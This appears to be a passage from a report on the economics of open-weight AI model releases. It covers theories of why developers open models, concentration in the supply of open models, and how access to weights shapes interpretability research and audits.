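Economists who study release decisions mostly ask when a profit-seeking company would earn more by publishing a model's weights than by keeping them private, and set aside what companies say. A company that publishes the weights loses fees, because customers can run the model themselves or buy access from a cheaper host. Publishing also helps competitors, who can study the model and build on it. In return, the company may sell more of its other products, reach users who would never have paid, and learn from what those users build.

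Suppose a developer would lose $60 million of its $100 million in annual API fees by opening its model. Opening pays if the gains are worth more than $60 million, either at once or over several years. Economists disagree mainly about which gain is large enough to outweigh the loss.

### Selling something else

Two products are complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with printers and ink. An AI model's complements include the chips that run it, hosting services and the software that puts it to use. Caixin Global's *The Real Flaw in China's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the July letter's case in these terms: open weights may reduce model developers' margins, but they enlarge the markets for chips, cloud computing and business software. Even large investors in closed developers signed the letter, which makes sense if they expect most of the profit to come from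 applications.

Leisten (2025), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, compares a closed market with an open one. In the closed market, a company designs every version of its model and sells access. In the open market, it builds a general model that outside developers adapt to their own purposes and run without paying. The company can earn more in the open market under some conditions, because outsiders do the fine-tuning. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, explain that a complement such as hosting must be profitable enough and that outsiders' applications must increase demand for it.

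A choice that is profitable for the company isn't necessarily best for everyone. Leisten finds that the markets for open and closed models both produce too many models, and that open models are often too specialised while closed ones are too general.

Alibaba fits the theory well, since it publishes its Qwen models and charges for running them on its cloud. Moonshot and Z.ai sell coding subscriptions based on models that anyone can download. According to *What comes next with open models*, a March 2026 essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, demand for these subscriptions is high because most people would rather pay for a cheap service than work out how to run the model.

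In the same essay, Lambert doubts that complements can pay for open models in general. He thinks very few businesses have a financial reason to build them, and that the one clear exception is Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run models. Competing seriously costs billions of dollars, which extra sales of the complement have to cover. Cloud companies can also free-ride by hosting open models that somebody else paid to train, so selling a complement gives a company a stronger reason to want open models to exist than to build one itself.

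Usage doesn't easily turn into income either. According to *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, open models account for a third of usage but only four per cent of the value captured. Such figures are rough, because nobody can count what people run on their own machines. The expense of leaving a closed model may partly explain the difference. The researcher Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that people build "a whole ecosystem" around one, and that an estimate of $25 billion in possible annual savings from open models leaves out the cost of switching.

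*Old Moats for New Models* argues that companies that control complements will probably dominate the AI market, as incumbents did during earlier major technological changes. It suggests that the best hope for open models may be a "rogue" technology giant that chooses openness. Meta was such a company until it began selling access itself, so this hope depends on one company's circumstances not changing.

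### How openness wins adopters

Jamison and Yu, economists at the University of Florida, have tried to estimate the gains and losses from data. Their theory has two stages. A model's owner chooses how open to make it, on a scale that runs from just above 0 to 1. Outside developers then choose which model to build on, if any. The owner anticipates their choices, so the analysis starts with them:

*πᵢⱼ* = *A qⱼ* + *β Oⱼ* + *γ qⱼOⱼ* + *α pⱼ* + *λ Xⱼ* + *ξⱼ* + *εᵢⱼ*

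- *πᵢⱼ* is an index of how much outside developer *i* would gain from building on model *j*. It has no units and is not a sum of money.
- *qⱼ* is the model's quality, from 0 to 1, and *A* is the weight that developers give it.
- *Oⱼ* is the model's openness, and *β* is its weight.
- *qⱼOⱼ* is quality multiplied by openness, and *γ* captures whether openness matters more or less for better models.
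- *pⱼ* is the cost of using the model, which for an open-weight model is mostly computing power. *α* is negative if higher costs put developers off.
- *Xⱼ* stands for other recorded traits, such as whether the model follows instructions, and *λ* for their weights.
- *ξⱼ* is any appeal of the model that the data do not record.
- *εᵢⱼ* is the personal taste of developer *i*.

Let *Dⱼ* be everything on the right except personal taste. On a standard assumption about how tastes vary, the share of developers who choose model *j* is

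*sⱼ* = exp(*Dⱼ*) / (1 + Σ exp(*Dₖ*))

The sum covers all the models on offer, including *j*. The 1 represents the outside option of adopting none of them, which has an index of 0.

In a market with a single rival whose index is 1, a model with an index of 0.5 gets 1.65 / (1 + 2.72 + 1.65), or about 31 per cent of developers. If its index rises to 1, it gets 2.72 / (1 + 2.72 + 2.72), or about 42 per cent. The rival's share falls from 51 to 42 per cent, and the share of developers who adopt nothing falls from 19 to 16 per cent. Both shares fall by about a sixth. The formula always reduces the alternatives in proportion to their existing shares, which is unrealistic when one rival is a much closer substitute than another.

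To estimate the weights, Jamison and Yu counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on each model each month from July 2023 to October 2025. The data cover 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, and the adoption estimate uses 475 monthly observations. They measured quality with Artificial Analysis's benchmark index. For openness, they averaged each model's scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 on six criteria, which were model weights, licence, disclosure of training data, description of the design, ease of fine-tuning, and ease of running the model.

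Developers preferred better models and, on the whole, more open ones. The estimates of *β* and *γ* are 6.453 and −14.923, so a small increase in openness changes the index by 6.453 − 14.923*q* times that increase. The multiplier is about 3.9 for a model of median quality, 0.169. Replacing a custom licence with a standard open-source one adds half a mark out of six, or 0.083, to openness. For the median-quality model, this raises the index by about 0.33, two-thirds of the rise in the example.

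The benefit shrinks as quality increases and disappears at a quality of about 0.43. For the best model in the data, which has a quality of 0.575, the same change of licence would lower the index by about 0.18. Jamison and Yu suggest that openness is less useful for better models because these need so much computing power that most people have to use them through a cloud service anyway, but they did not test this.

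The openness measure may produce part of the pattern. Two of the six marks depend on whether ordinary hardware can fine-tune and run the model, so a large model scores as less open even if its owner withholds nothing. DeepSeek-R1 gets 0 for fine-tuning and 0.5 for running, while smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it get full marks for both. The licence marks also aren't fully consistent. The scoring rules give 0.5 to custom licences such as Llama's, but Llama 3.2 3B, which has one, received a 1.

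### From adopters to a better next model

Adopters are also valuable because the owner can learn from them. Outsiders publish training data and fine-tuning recipes, and find unusual failures and safety weaknesses, sometimes more efficiently than the owner's own staff. Jamison and Yu represent this with a second equation:

*q′* = *ρq* + *θₛE* + *θₚS* + *ω*

Here *q′* is the quality of the next version, *q* is the quality of the current version, *E* is the number of developers who have built on the current version, *S* is the size of the next version, and *ω* is luck. The estimate of *ρ* is 0.51, so about half of a model's quality carries over to the next version. The estimate of *θₛ* is 0.0005, so a hundred more adopters are associated with an improvement of about 0.05 in the next version's quality, which is large relative to the median quality of 0.169.

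It is also the weakest part of the argument. The estimate uses only 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Unlike the adoption estimate, it does not control for the date. Between 2023 and 2025, models improved rapidly and a growing number of people built on them, so general progress could produce the same correlation even if owners learned nothing from outsiders.

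Interpretability research could be part of this learning, since it can reveal faults the owner would want to fix. But *E* includes only people who build on a model, so a group that downloads the weights, finds a flaw and publishes a paper does not increase *E*.

### Short-run and long-run returns

An owner has chosen the best level of openness when a little more would cost exactly as much as it brings in. In the notation of Jamison and Yu, slightly simplified, this is

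*κO* + *μe*^(−*zΔ*) = *φX₁* + *νX₂*

The left side is the cost of a little more openness. The term *κO* grows with openness because competitors can copy more. The other term is an extra cost for models close to the frontier, where *Δ* is the distance from the best model and *μ* and *z* control how large the cost is and how fast it fades. On the right, *X₁* is the number of additional adopters now, and *φ* is what each is worth immediately, for example in sales of other services. *X₂* combines those adopters with the improvement they bring to the next model, and *ν* converts that improvement into later income.

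Habibi (2025) treats opening a model as trading immediate fees for faster technical progress, and finds that the incentive to open may weaken as a model approaches the frontier, because the best model on the market can earn high fees. A company with a mediocre model gives up little by publishing it, since few people would have paid much for it.

Jamison and Yu estimate *μ* at about zero, but this probably doesn't contradict Habibi. Better models also tend to be closer to the frontier, where the adoption equation already makes openness less rewarding, and the data can hardly separate that effect from the one *μ* measures. Their openness scores do fall near the frontier, though the marks for hardware would lower them there anyway.

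Their main finding is that the short-run benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs. The estimate of *φ* is 0.03 (standard error 0.016), so it may be zero. The estimate of *ν* is clearly positive, at 1,724 (standard error 209). They conclude that owners open models mainly as an investment in later ones.

In separate estimates for each owner, only Alibaba has a clearly positive short-run return, which fits its cloud business. The returns for Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek could be zero. However, this is weak evidence that Alibaba and DeepSeek differ, because DeepSeek's margin of error includes Alibaba's figure.

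### How the long-run value depends on an assumption

Outsiders can't observe what openness costs a company, so Jamison and Yu inferred it. They assumed that each additional adopter was worth 2.5 immediately, ignored the future, and calculated which costs would have led owners to choose the level of openness they did. They then treated those costs as known and used them to estimate the short-run and long-run values.

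The steps are inconsistent because the costs come from assuming an immediate value of 2.5 per adopter, but the value then estimated from those costs is 0.03, about an eightieth as much. The natural remedy would have been to repeat the calculation with the new value until the two matched, but the paper reports that this procedure was numerically unstable.

They also tried other starting values. Starting from 5 instead of 2.5 doubles the cost parameter *κ* from 105 to 211 and roughly doubles both values, as expected from a change of units. Starting from 1 should therefore give a *κ* of about 42, but the reported figure is 0.0016, which suggests that the search for the best-fitting costs is unreliable.

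Most of the return is still long-run in all these versions. But the equation includes only two kinds of return, both from adoption. If a popular open model also helps its owner hire researchers, raise money or please a government, those benefits can end up in the estimated value of a better next model. This makes the explanation that developers open models to learn from adopters less believable than the finding that immediate sales don't explain openness.

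Jamison and Yu tested their method on simulated data with the immediate value set at 2.5, and recovered 2.498. This confirms that the calculation works when the theory is true and the costs are known, but not that the theory is true or the assumed costs are right.

The theory also fails to explain why the best open models are open. In the theory, openness makes money, now or later, only by attracting adopters, and the estimates imply that above a quality of 0.43, more openness drives adopters away. Opening such a model further would lose its owner money both now and later, so the owner should open it as little as possible. Yet people could download models well above that quality, and those are the most useful to researchers who want to study models close to the frontier.

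The data contain no closed models, which is the most serious limitation for anyone interested in access. All 95 models get full marks for weights, so the estimates compare open-weight releases that are otherwise more or less open. They don't explain why one company publishes weights and another doesn't. Closed models appear only within the outside option, and Jamison and Yu define the size of the market so that this option has a third of it by assumption. The companies in the data had also already decided that opening was worthwhile, so their returns may be better than other companies could expect.

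### Openness that helps a rival

In Jamison and Yu's equation, the help that openness gives to competitors is a single cost. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains where such a cost comes from, using a theory with no estimates from data. In the theory, a developer sells access to an AI model to a customer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, and the customer spends money adapting the model to its product. Later a competitor offers another model, and the customer decides whether to switch.

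Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But it also makes switching to the competitor's model easier, because the customer can reuse some of the published tools and technical details there. Greater use of the first model makes switching harder, because the customer learns more about how that model behaves and fails, and in the basic version of the theory this knowledge is useless for any other model.

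If fees are equal, the customer stays when *kQ* ≥ *η*, where *η* is the first model's openness, *Q* is how much the customer used it, and *k* is the strength of learning. For example, when *Q* is 2 and *k* is 0.2, the developer loses the customer if openness exceeds 0.4.

Xu and colleagues show that the developer chooses one of three strategies. The figures in the table come from their formulas, using three values of *k* and the other settings from one of their illustrations. The developer can charge 0.5 or 2.5, and the maximum openness is 1.5.

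| Strategy | Strength of learning, *k* | Fee | Openness | Initial use, *Q* | Customer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Switches |
| Defend | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Stays |
| Dominate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer would require too much secrecy to be worthwhile, so the developer opens the model fully, charges a high fee while it can and lets the customer go. When learning is stronger, keeping the customer is worthwhile, and the developer restricts openness to make leaving harder. When learning is stronger still, a low fee encourages so much use that the customer's experience keeps it from leaving, and the developer can be fairly open again.

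A company may therefore become less open just as its customers become more loyal, then open up later without any change of principle. A single reversal does not show that the company has changed direction permanently.

In theory, a law requiring openness could also backfire. In the last row of the table, full openness would cause the customer to leave even at the low fee. The developer would have no reason to keep the fee low and would raise it to 2.5, and initial use would fall from 5.1 to 3.1. The competitor's model would be easier to adapt afterwards, so the law does harm overall only if the early loss exceeds that later gain. Xu and colleagues call this case an openness trap. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience with them.

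*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* studies how strictly a regulator should define "open source" and finds that the best range of definitions depends on how well the AI model performs.

The results don't apply directly to decisions about releasing weights. Xu and colleagues use "openness" to mean anything that makes a model easier to adapt, including documentation and tools, so a developer could become more open in their sense without giving interpretability researchers access to any internals. They also assume that the competing models are about equally capable and that the customer initially has only one supplier. Once weights are public, other companies can host the model and undercut a high fee, which would hurt the Harvest strategy in particular. A licence that charges large hosts would give the developer back some control over the price.

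### Which release choices the theories explain

The theories best explain why companies release small models openly and keep large ones closed. Google, OpenAI and Meta keep the models that can earn the highest fees closed and publish weaker ones that attract users. Habibi's argument about the frontier predicts this without depending on Jamison and Yu's doubtful cost estimates. It also explains why most of the companies that publish their strongest models are behind the leaders. Companies that are behind have less to lose in fees and need attention more. Lambert observes in Interconnects that one good open release can win wide use without a marketing campaign.

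Changes in licences mostly fit the theories too. Alderson reports in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Moonshot requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to name Kimi K2.6 prominently if it uses the model, and that Alibaba increasingly releases models first, or only, through its API. Both companies sell access, so they gain from limiting what other hosts can do with their models. DeepSeek also sells API access, but it made its licence more permissive. Perhaps it values adoption more than the others do, but none of the theories would have predicted that.

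The theories explain the direction of Meta's change better than its timing. Jamison and Yu quote Meta's 2024 statement that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", and once that changed, openness cost the company more. But their estimates, from data that end in October 2025, suggest that Meta opened its models mainly for future benefits. Six months after the data end, Meta released its next major model closed. Either those benefits were smaller than the estimates imply, or Meta changed its mind about them when Llama 4 disappointed users.

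Old closed models are also hard for these theories to explain. A model that has fallen far behind the frontier earns little, so in Jamison and Yu's theory it should be among the cheapest to open. Yet Anthropic keeps its old Claude models closed. The reason may be that opening them would help rivals, which is the cost Xu and colleagues analyse. But their theory doesn't cover how long published design details stay valuable, so it can't predict when a company would open an old model.

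None of the theories includes safety as a motive. The cost of openness in Jamison and Yu's theory rises smoothly, but the danger developers describe would be close to zero for most models and very large for one that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company weighing that danger might publish one model and withhold a slightly better one, even if both would earn the same. Anthropic gives this kind of reasoning for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, and it can't be derived from estimates of adoption or fees.

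State subsidies let a Chinese developer publish models that don't pay for themselves, and an American ban on those models would reduce what the developer gains from foreign adopters. Recruitment could matter too if researchers prefer employers who let them publish their work, though nobody has estimated how much that is worth. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks most companies now building open models do it out of hope, principle or generosity. If so, theories based on profit won't predict their releases well.

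The theories also give little reason to expect companies to release fully open models, because publishing the training data would bring few extra adopters and competitors could use it to train their models. Of the ten models for which Jamison and Yu print detailed openness scores, none gets full marks for disclosing its data, and six get zero. Commercial incentives can lead companies to release weights, but researchers who also need the training data depend mostly on institutions such as Ai2.

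## Counts of who releases open models and which models researchers study

Because few companies profit from publishing strong models, interpretability researchers may have to rely on a small number of developers. That number depends on what one counts. Hugging Face hosts millions of open models, but a tiny fraction of them account for almost all downloads, and only a few developers publish models near the frontier.

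The number of developers near the frontier matters most to researchers studying advanced behaviour. A researcher studying grammar can use almost any language model, but one studying how a model plans a long cyberattack, or whether it can tell a test from real use, needs a model that can do these things.

### How to measure concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl index, also called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index or HHI. To calculate it, economists square each developer's share and add the results:

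*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *sₙ*²

The index is 1 when one developer has a 100% share and close to 0 when many developers have tiny shares. Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, have each released a quarter of all open models. Most people download A's models, but only D's are near the frontier.

| | A | B | C | D | *H* | 1/*H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 4.0 |
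| Downloads | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Near-frontier models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The last column gives the number of equally large developers that would produce the same index. If D stops publishing, most releases and downloads continue, but researchers who need near-frontier models get no new ones.

### Releases and downloads

Hugging Face had more than three million public models at the end of November 2026, according to Ifeng's *Hugging Face Report: Chinese Models Lead Global Open-Source AI* (2026). Hugging Face's figures from the summer, reported in Wallstreetcn's *Over the Past Seven Months, US Open-Source Models Have Been Copying China's Homework*, show that 85.6 per cent of models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times since their release, and that 1.5 per cent accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads.

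Counting releases also gives an odd ranking of developers. Nvidia and AMD added the most new models in the first seven months of 2026, more than 200 each. Many are versions that run well on the companies' own chips, so they partly advertise the hardware. AMD uploaded many converted copies of very large models but no original model with more than 100 billion weights. Most American releases above that size were adaptations of Chinese models. A converted copy may be easier to run, but an interpretability researcher can learn little from it that they couldn't learn from the original.

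In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download of each model per user per day. For most results, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using.

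| Where the uploader is based | Whole period | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users with no affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |

No single uploader accounts for a large share of downloads. Google led over the whole period with 6.5 per cent. Among models created in the final year, the LM Studio community led with 16.4 per cent, followed by DeepSeek with 9.6, Comfy with 5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen with 4.6. The shares of the ten largest uploaders imply a Herfindahl index of about 0.05 for that year, the level that 20 uploaders with equal shares would produce.

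This makes researchers' choice of suppliers look wider than it is. The LM Studio community and Comfy mostly repackage other developers' models, and someone who downloads a compressed copy of a Qwen model still depends on Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues therefore repeated some of the analysis, crediting each download to the developer of the original model. Even then, developers outside the top 20 accounted for more than half of downloads by 2025. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* explains that a copy whose page doesn't name the original is still credited to its uploader, so the real figure is probably lower.

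Downloads used to be much more concentrated. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of them, and the United States had more than 60 per cent. The paper gives Herfindahl indices for 2021 of about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but the two figures must be swapped, since a country with more than 60 per cent contributes over 0.36 by itself. Both indices fell after the release of Stable Diffusion, when thousands of people began publishing their own adaptations of it. They started to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew. Longpre and colleagues find the same fall and rise whether they include models of any age or only those less than six months old.

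Estimates of China's share vary widely. The paper gives 17.1 per cent for recent models, while Hugging Face (2026) reported 41 per cent for the past year. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table from the paper's public dashboard that gives China 44.2 per cent of downloads in 2025 and the United States 27.9. The dashboard uses public download counts, which are less precise than the records behind the paper. Its total for 2025 works out at about 6.1 billion downloads, nearly three times what the paper counted in five years. All three sources put China ahead of the United States, but the size of the lead depends on how downloads are counted.

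The same caution applies to a comparison from August 2026. In *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Zhang (2026) cites Hugging Face figures of 3 billion downloads for Qwen in six months, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Qwen is clearly popular, but it probably doesn't have seven times as many users as Google's open models.

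Download counts that cover all kinds of models are a poor guide to the supply of language models. In a sample of the most popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined closely, text generators had only about a fifth of downloads in 2025, slightly less than image generators. The median downloaded model had 406 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3.1.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, studied only language models, tracking about 1,500 of the main open ones. They combined data on downloads, performance, adaptation and use on hosting services. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Qwen replaced Llama as the default choice for many tasks that year, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

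Researchers who trace behaviour back to training data have a narrower choice of models. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models with available training data fell from 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 to about 40 per cent in 2025. The models people now adopt are less likely to come with their data, though this doesn't mean that older fully open models have disappeared.

### The supply near the frontier

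In mid-October 2026, Meta published Muse Spark Open, and the American startup Reflection announced its first model, Beam, and planned to release its weights later. Lambert wrote on 17 October that without these two models, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He estimated that the two had roughly halved the gap between the best American and the best Chinese open models. Chinese developers were still ahead in early December, when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Amazon's Ergo.

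One developer may release several of the twenty models, so there may be fewer suppliers than models. If Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Amazon are counted as near the frontier and given equal shares, the Herfindahl index is 0.17, more than three times the figure for downloads. Counting by country gives 0.56, because four of the six are Chinese. The exact values depend on which developers are counted as near the frontier, but the difference between them is important. If one developer stops publishing, researchers can turn to another of similar quality. Ifeng reports, for example, that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both solved 69 per cent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test. But a decision by the Chinese government to restrict releases, or by the American government to restrict the use of Chinese models, could affect four of the six suppliers at once.

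Size further limits the supply of models that researchers can use. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open-weight model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, according to Wallstreetcn. In five of those months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi concentrate on large models, while Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes. A university group with one graphics card therefore gets much more use from Qwen than from Moonshot's best model. Among models of known size, those with more than 100 billion weights account for 1 per cent of all-time downloads, and those with fewer than 1 billion account for 83 per cent.

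People do use large models through hosting services. One such service, OpenRouter, passes customers' requests to many different models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and that seven of those eight were Chinese. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter a skewed sample because customers use it particularly for models that are hard to reach elsewhere. An open model is no more useful for interpretability than a closed one when the hosting service returns only text.

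### What researchers do with weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied papers rather than download records, which don't show who is doing research. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has a database of scholarly articles. They chose eight families of open-weight models, searched for papers that named them in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family, keeping those that used a model in a way that required its weights.

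| Model family | Release | Papers found with at least two citations | Papers reviewed | Papers that needed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1,163 | 100 | 49 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 522 | 100 | 58 |
| Falcon | June 2023 | 229 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 226 | 100 | 50 |
| Mistral | October 2023 | 197 | 100 | 66 |
| Qwen | September 2023 | 35 | 35 | 11 |
| Qwen 1.5 | February 2024 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
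| Phi-3 | April 2024 | 11 | 11 | 6 |

The last column adds up to 258 papers, or 242 without duplicates. That total doesn't measure popularity, because the reviewers stopped at 100 papers per family. The number of papers found is a better indication, and GPT-2 accounts for nearly half of the papers found. But GPT-2 had more than five years to collect papers and citations before the search, while Llama 3 had less than one.

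About 67 per cent of the 258 papers trained a model further. In 27 per cent, researchers analysed a model's weights, activations or design, which Miller and colleagues call examination. One group worked out how certain layers help form a prediction. Another edited single layers and found that even minor changes could make the model give harmful answers. Examination is broader than interpretability, since it also includes attacks that use gradients to design inputs that break a model's safeguards.

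Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found 137 that used them. Of these, 129 used GPT-4 or Claude 3, all by studying the model's answers to prompts. None trained the model further, although OpenAI offered a service for doing so. A separate search turned up the other eight papers, which had fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Users of OpenAI's service could see a few measures of training progress but nothing inside the model. During the study, OpenAI also cut the upload limit for training data from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes, so an experiment could have become impossible after a researcher planned it.

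The comparison is partly circular. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted open-weight models, so the remaining papers were bound to show uses that closed models don't support. The closed-model half is better evidence, because those papers could include any use the developers allowed.

The 27 per cent figure is also weak evidence about interpretability as a field. The model families had to be popular and do well on benchmarks, which excluded fully open ones such as BLOOM and Olmo. The newest models included were from April 2024, before the large rise in Chinese releases.

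Universities contributed to 87 per cent of the 258 papers and companies to 50 per cent. In 35 per cent, the two worked together. Universities probably appear so often because they publish more than companies and can rarely afford to train large models. Researchers at American organisations contributed to about 65 per cent of the papers and researchers at Chinese ones to 38 per cent, with both countries involved in 12 per cent. A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, which officials discussed in July 2026, could therefore affect some of this research even if it exempted universities.

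### Weak models when better ones were available

In another survey, reported in *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined how capable the models in interpretability papers were. They took 184 papers from a review of the field, noted the largest open-weight model studied in each, and compared the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which random guessing gets 25 per cent.

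Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent, and few studied models that scored 70 per cent or more. Better open-weight models had come out in the meantime, but most researchers had not switched to them. The count probably understates the gap, since it used the largest model in each paper and many papers also studied smaller ones.

These figures are now out of date, and more recent evidence is anecdotal. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, a reproduction study from June 2025, used GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B (part of a family of fully open models from EleutherAI) because the original experiment had used them. It added Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the results held for a newer model.

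*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026), a paper on how models count the letters in a word, used models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. All of them were released in 2024, and the largest had 9 billion weights. They are far better than GPT-2, but by the time of the paper anyone could download models with a hundred times as many weights. If such papers are typical, researchers have moved on from GPT-2 but still study models well behind the best open ones.

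The two papers also suggest that researchers rely on Meta, Google and Alibaba because these developers have published capable models small enough to run on one graphics card. Moonshot and Z.ai matter much less to this kind of work, even though their models are closer to the frontier.

### BERT and the study of syntax

Research on grammar shows how long an early model can dominate a field. Google published BERT in 2018. BERT learns by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas models such as GPT and Claude predict the next token from the text before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes how BERT's release led to a wave of research on its internals, known as "BERTology".

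*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles published up to July 2025 on what language models know about syntax. It records 3,074 results, each for a particular model, language and grammatical phenomenon. BERT accounts for 30 per cent of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58 per cent. Fifty-nine per cent of the articles studied only models that read text in both directions, 28 per cent studied only models that predict the next token, and 13 per cent compared the two.

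Graichen and colleagues think BERT is dominant because it was available early, performs well and suits many research questions. The advantage of being early can grow, because once there are hundreds of results for BERT, a researcher who uses it can compare a new finding with old ones, reuse other people's code and spend less time justifying the choice of model.

But the review can't separate this effect from BERT's merits. On a standard test of English grammar, models that read in both directions tended to do better than those that predict the next token, so BERT may have been a good model for studying syntax. A total that goes back to 2018 also favours a model available for the whole period.

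Researchers later switched to models that predict the next token for most work on syntax. The number of probing studies on models that read in both directions fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential paper pointed out that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. This objection may have changed researchers' choice of model as much as the arrival of better models did.

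The concentration on BERT may have done little harm to research on syntax. It would be more worrying in research on deception or long-term planning, because BERT can't do either, and findings about it might not apply to models that can.

### Withheld weights or missing hardware?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name two obstacles to studying the most capable models. Companies withhold the weights of the best ones, and researchers lack the computing power and engineering to run the largest open ones.

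Outsiders can't examine the activations of Claude or the closed GPT models, whatever hardware they have, because the developers withhold the weights. But that doesn't explain why somebody studies GPT-2 when Llama 3 is available. The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by months, while the letter-counting paper used models that were between one and two years old. The models that researchers like these study are further behind the best open model than that model is behind the best closed one.

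Memory requirements explain much of that gap. A weight usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 9 billion weights needs 18 gigabytes and fits easily on the 48-gigabyte graphics card used for the letter-counting paper. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, needs 1,632 gigabytes, or 34 such cards, just to hold its weights. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces this to nine cards but changes the model slightly.

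Researchers must then split the model across the cards and make their code read and alter activations in the right places on each one. New designs add to this work. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which Willison (2026) described in late November, passes text through the same group of layers several times. A tool written for models that run each layer once would have to distinguish between the passes.

Software developers report similar obstacles. In a survey that Mozilla published in 2026, 27 per cent of developers named high computing costs as a challenge in using open models, and 23 per cent named the complexity of running them. Only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. Most of these developers build products, so their answers are only a rough guide to what holds researchers back.

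Hardware doesn't fully explain which models researchers study. Mistral 7B, released in autumn 2023, needs about as much memory as Pythia 6.9B but scored about 60 per cent on MMLU, where Pythia does little better than guessing. Some researchers chose Pythia because its training data and checkpoints are public, unlike Mistral's. Others wanted to build on earlier results or had started their projects before Mistral came out. The reproduction study and the letter-counting paper both used TransformerLens, a software library for reading and altering activations, and a model that the library already supports takes less work to study. A weak model can also be the right choice for testing a new method because its internal workings are simpler.

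Hardware, engineering and habit therefore probably limit the choice of model in most published interpretability research more than companies' secrecy does. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, a group with one graphics card would still use Gemma. Secrecy matters most to the few groups that can already run the largest open-weight models. These groups publish few papers, but the obstacle is still important because they may be the best placed to study dangerous capabilities.

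Anthropic's researchers faced neither obstacle, and in 2024 they trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large model that the company was then selling. This suggests that at least some researchers choose a large model when they can. But these researchers also worked for a company with a particular interest in that model, and university groups do not.

Counts of papers can't show how much each obstacle matters, because they leave out research that people wanted to do but couldn't. A researcher who wanted to examine Claude but couldn't may have written about Llama instead, or written nothing. The counts also leave out any unpublished research that companies do on their closed models. Researchers' choices may in turn influence which models are released, since a developer that sees people using its small models has a reason to release more of them.

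Removing only one obstacle, either limited computing power or secrecy, would give better evidence of which one holds researchers back. Shared computing services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric remove the first. If groups that get free access to such a service still choose small models, a lack of computing power was not holding them back. If they switch to the largest models available and then ask for closed ones, secrecy will have become the main obstacle.

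## Experiments on what access to internals adds, and on open models as stand-ins for closed ones

A closed model's secrecy matters to interpretability researchers only if they could learn something from its internals that they can't learn from its answers or from an open-weight model. Recent experiments have tested both conditions, mostly on open-weight models, because measuring what an auditor loses with less access requires full access.

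### The case against black-box audits

At the start of 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models worked almost entirely from prompts and the models' answers. That year, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. Google had taken nearly the opposite position in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act, saying that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

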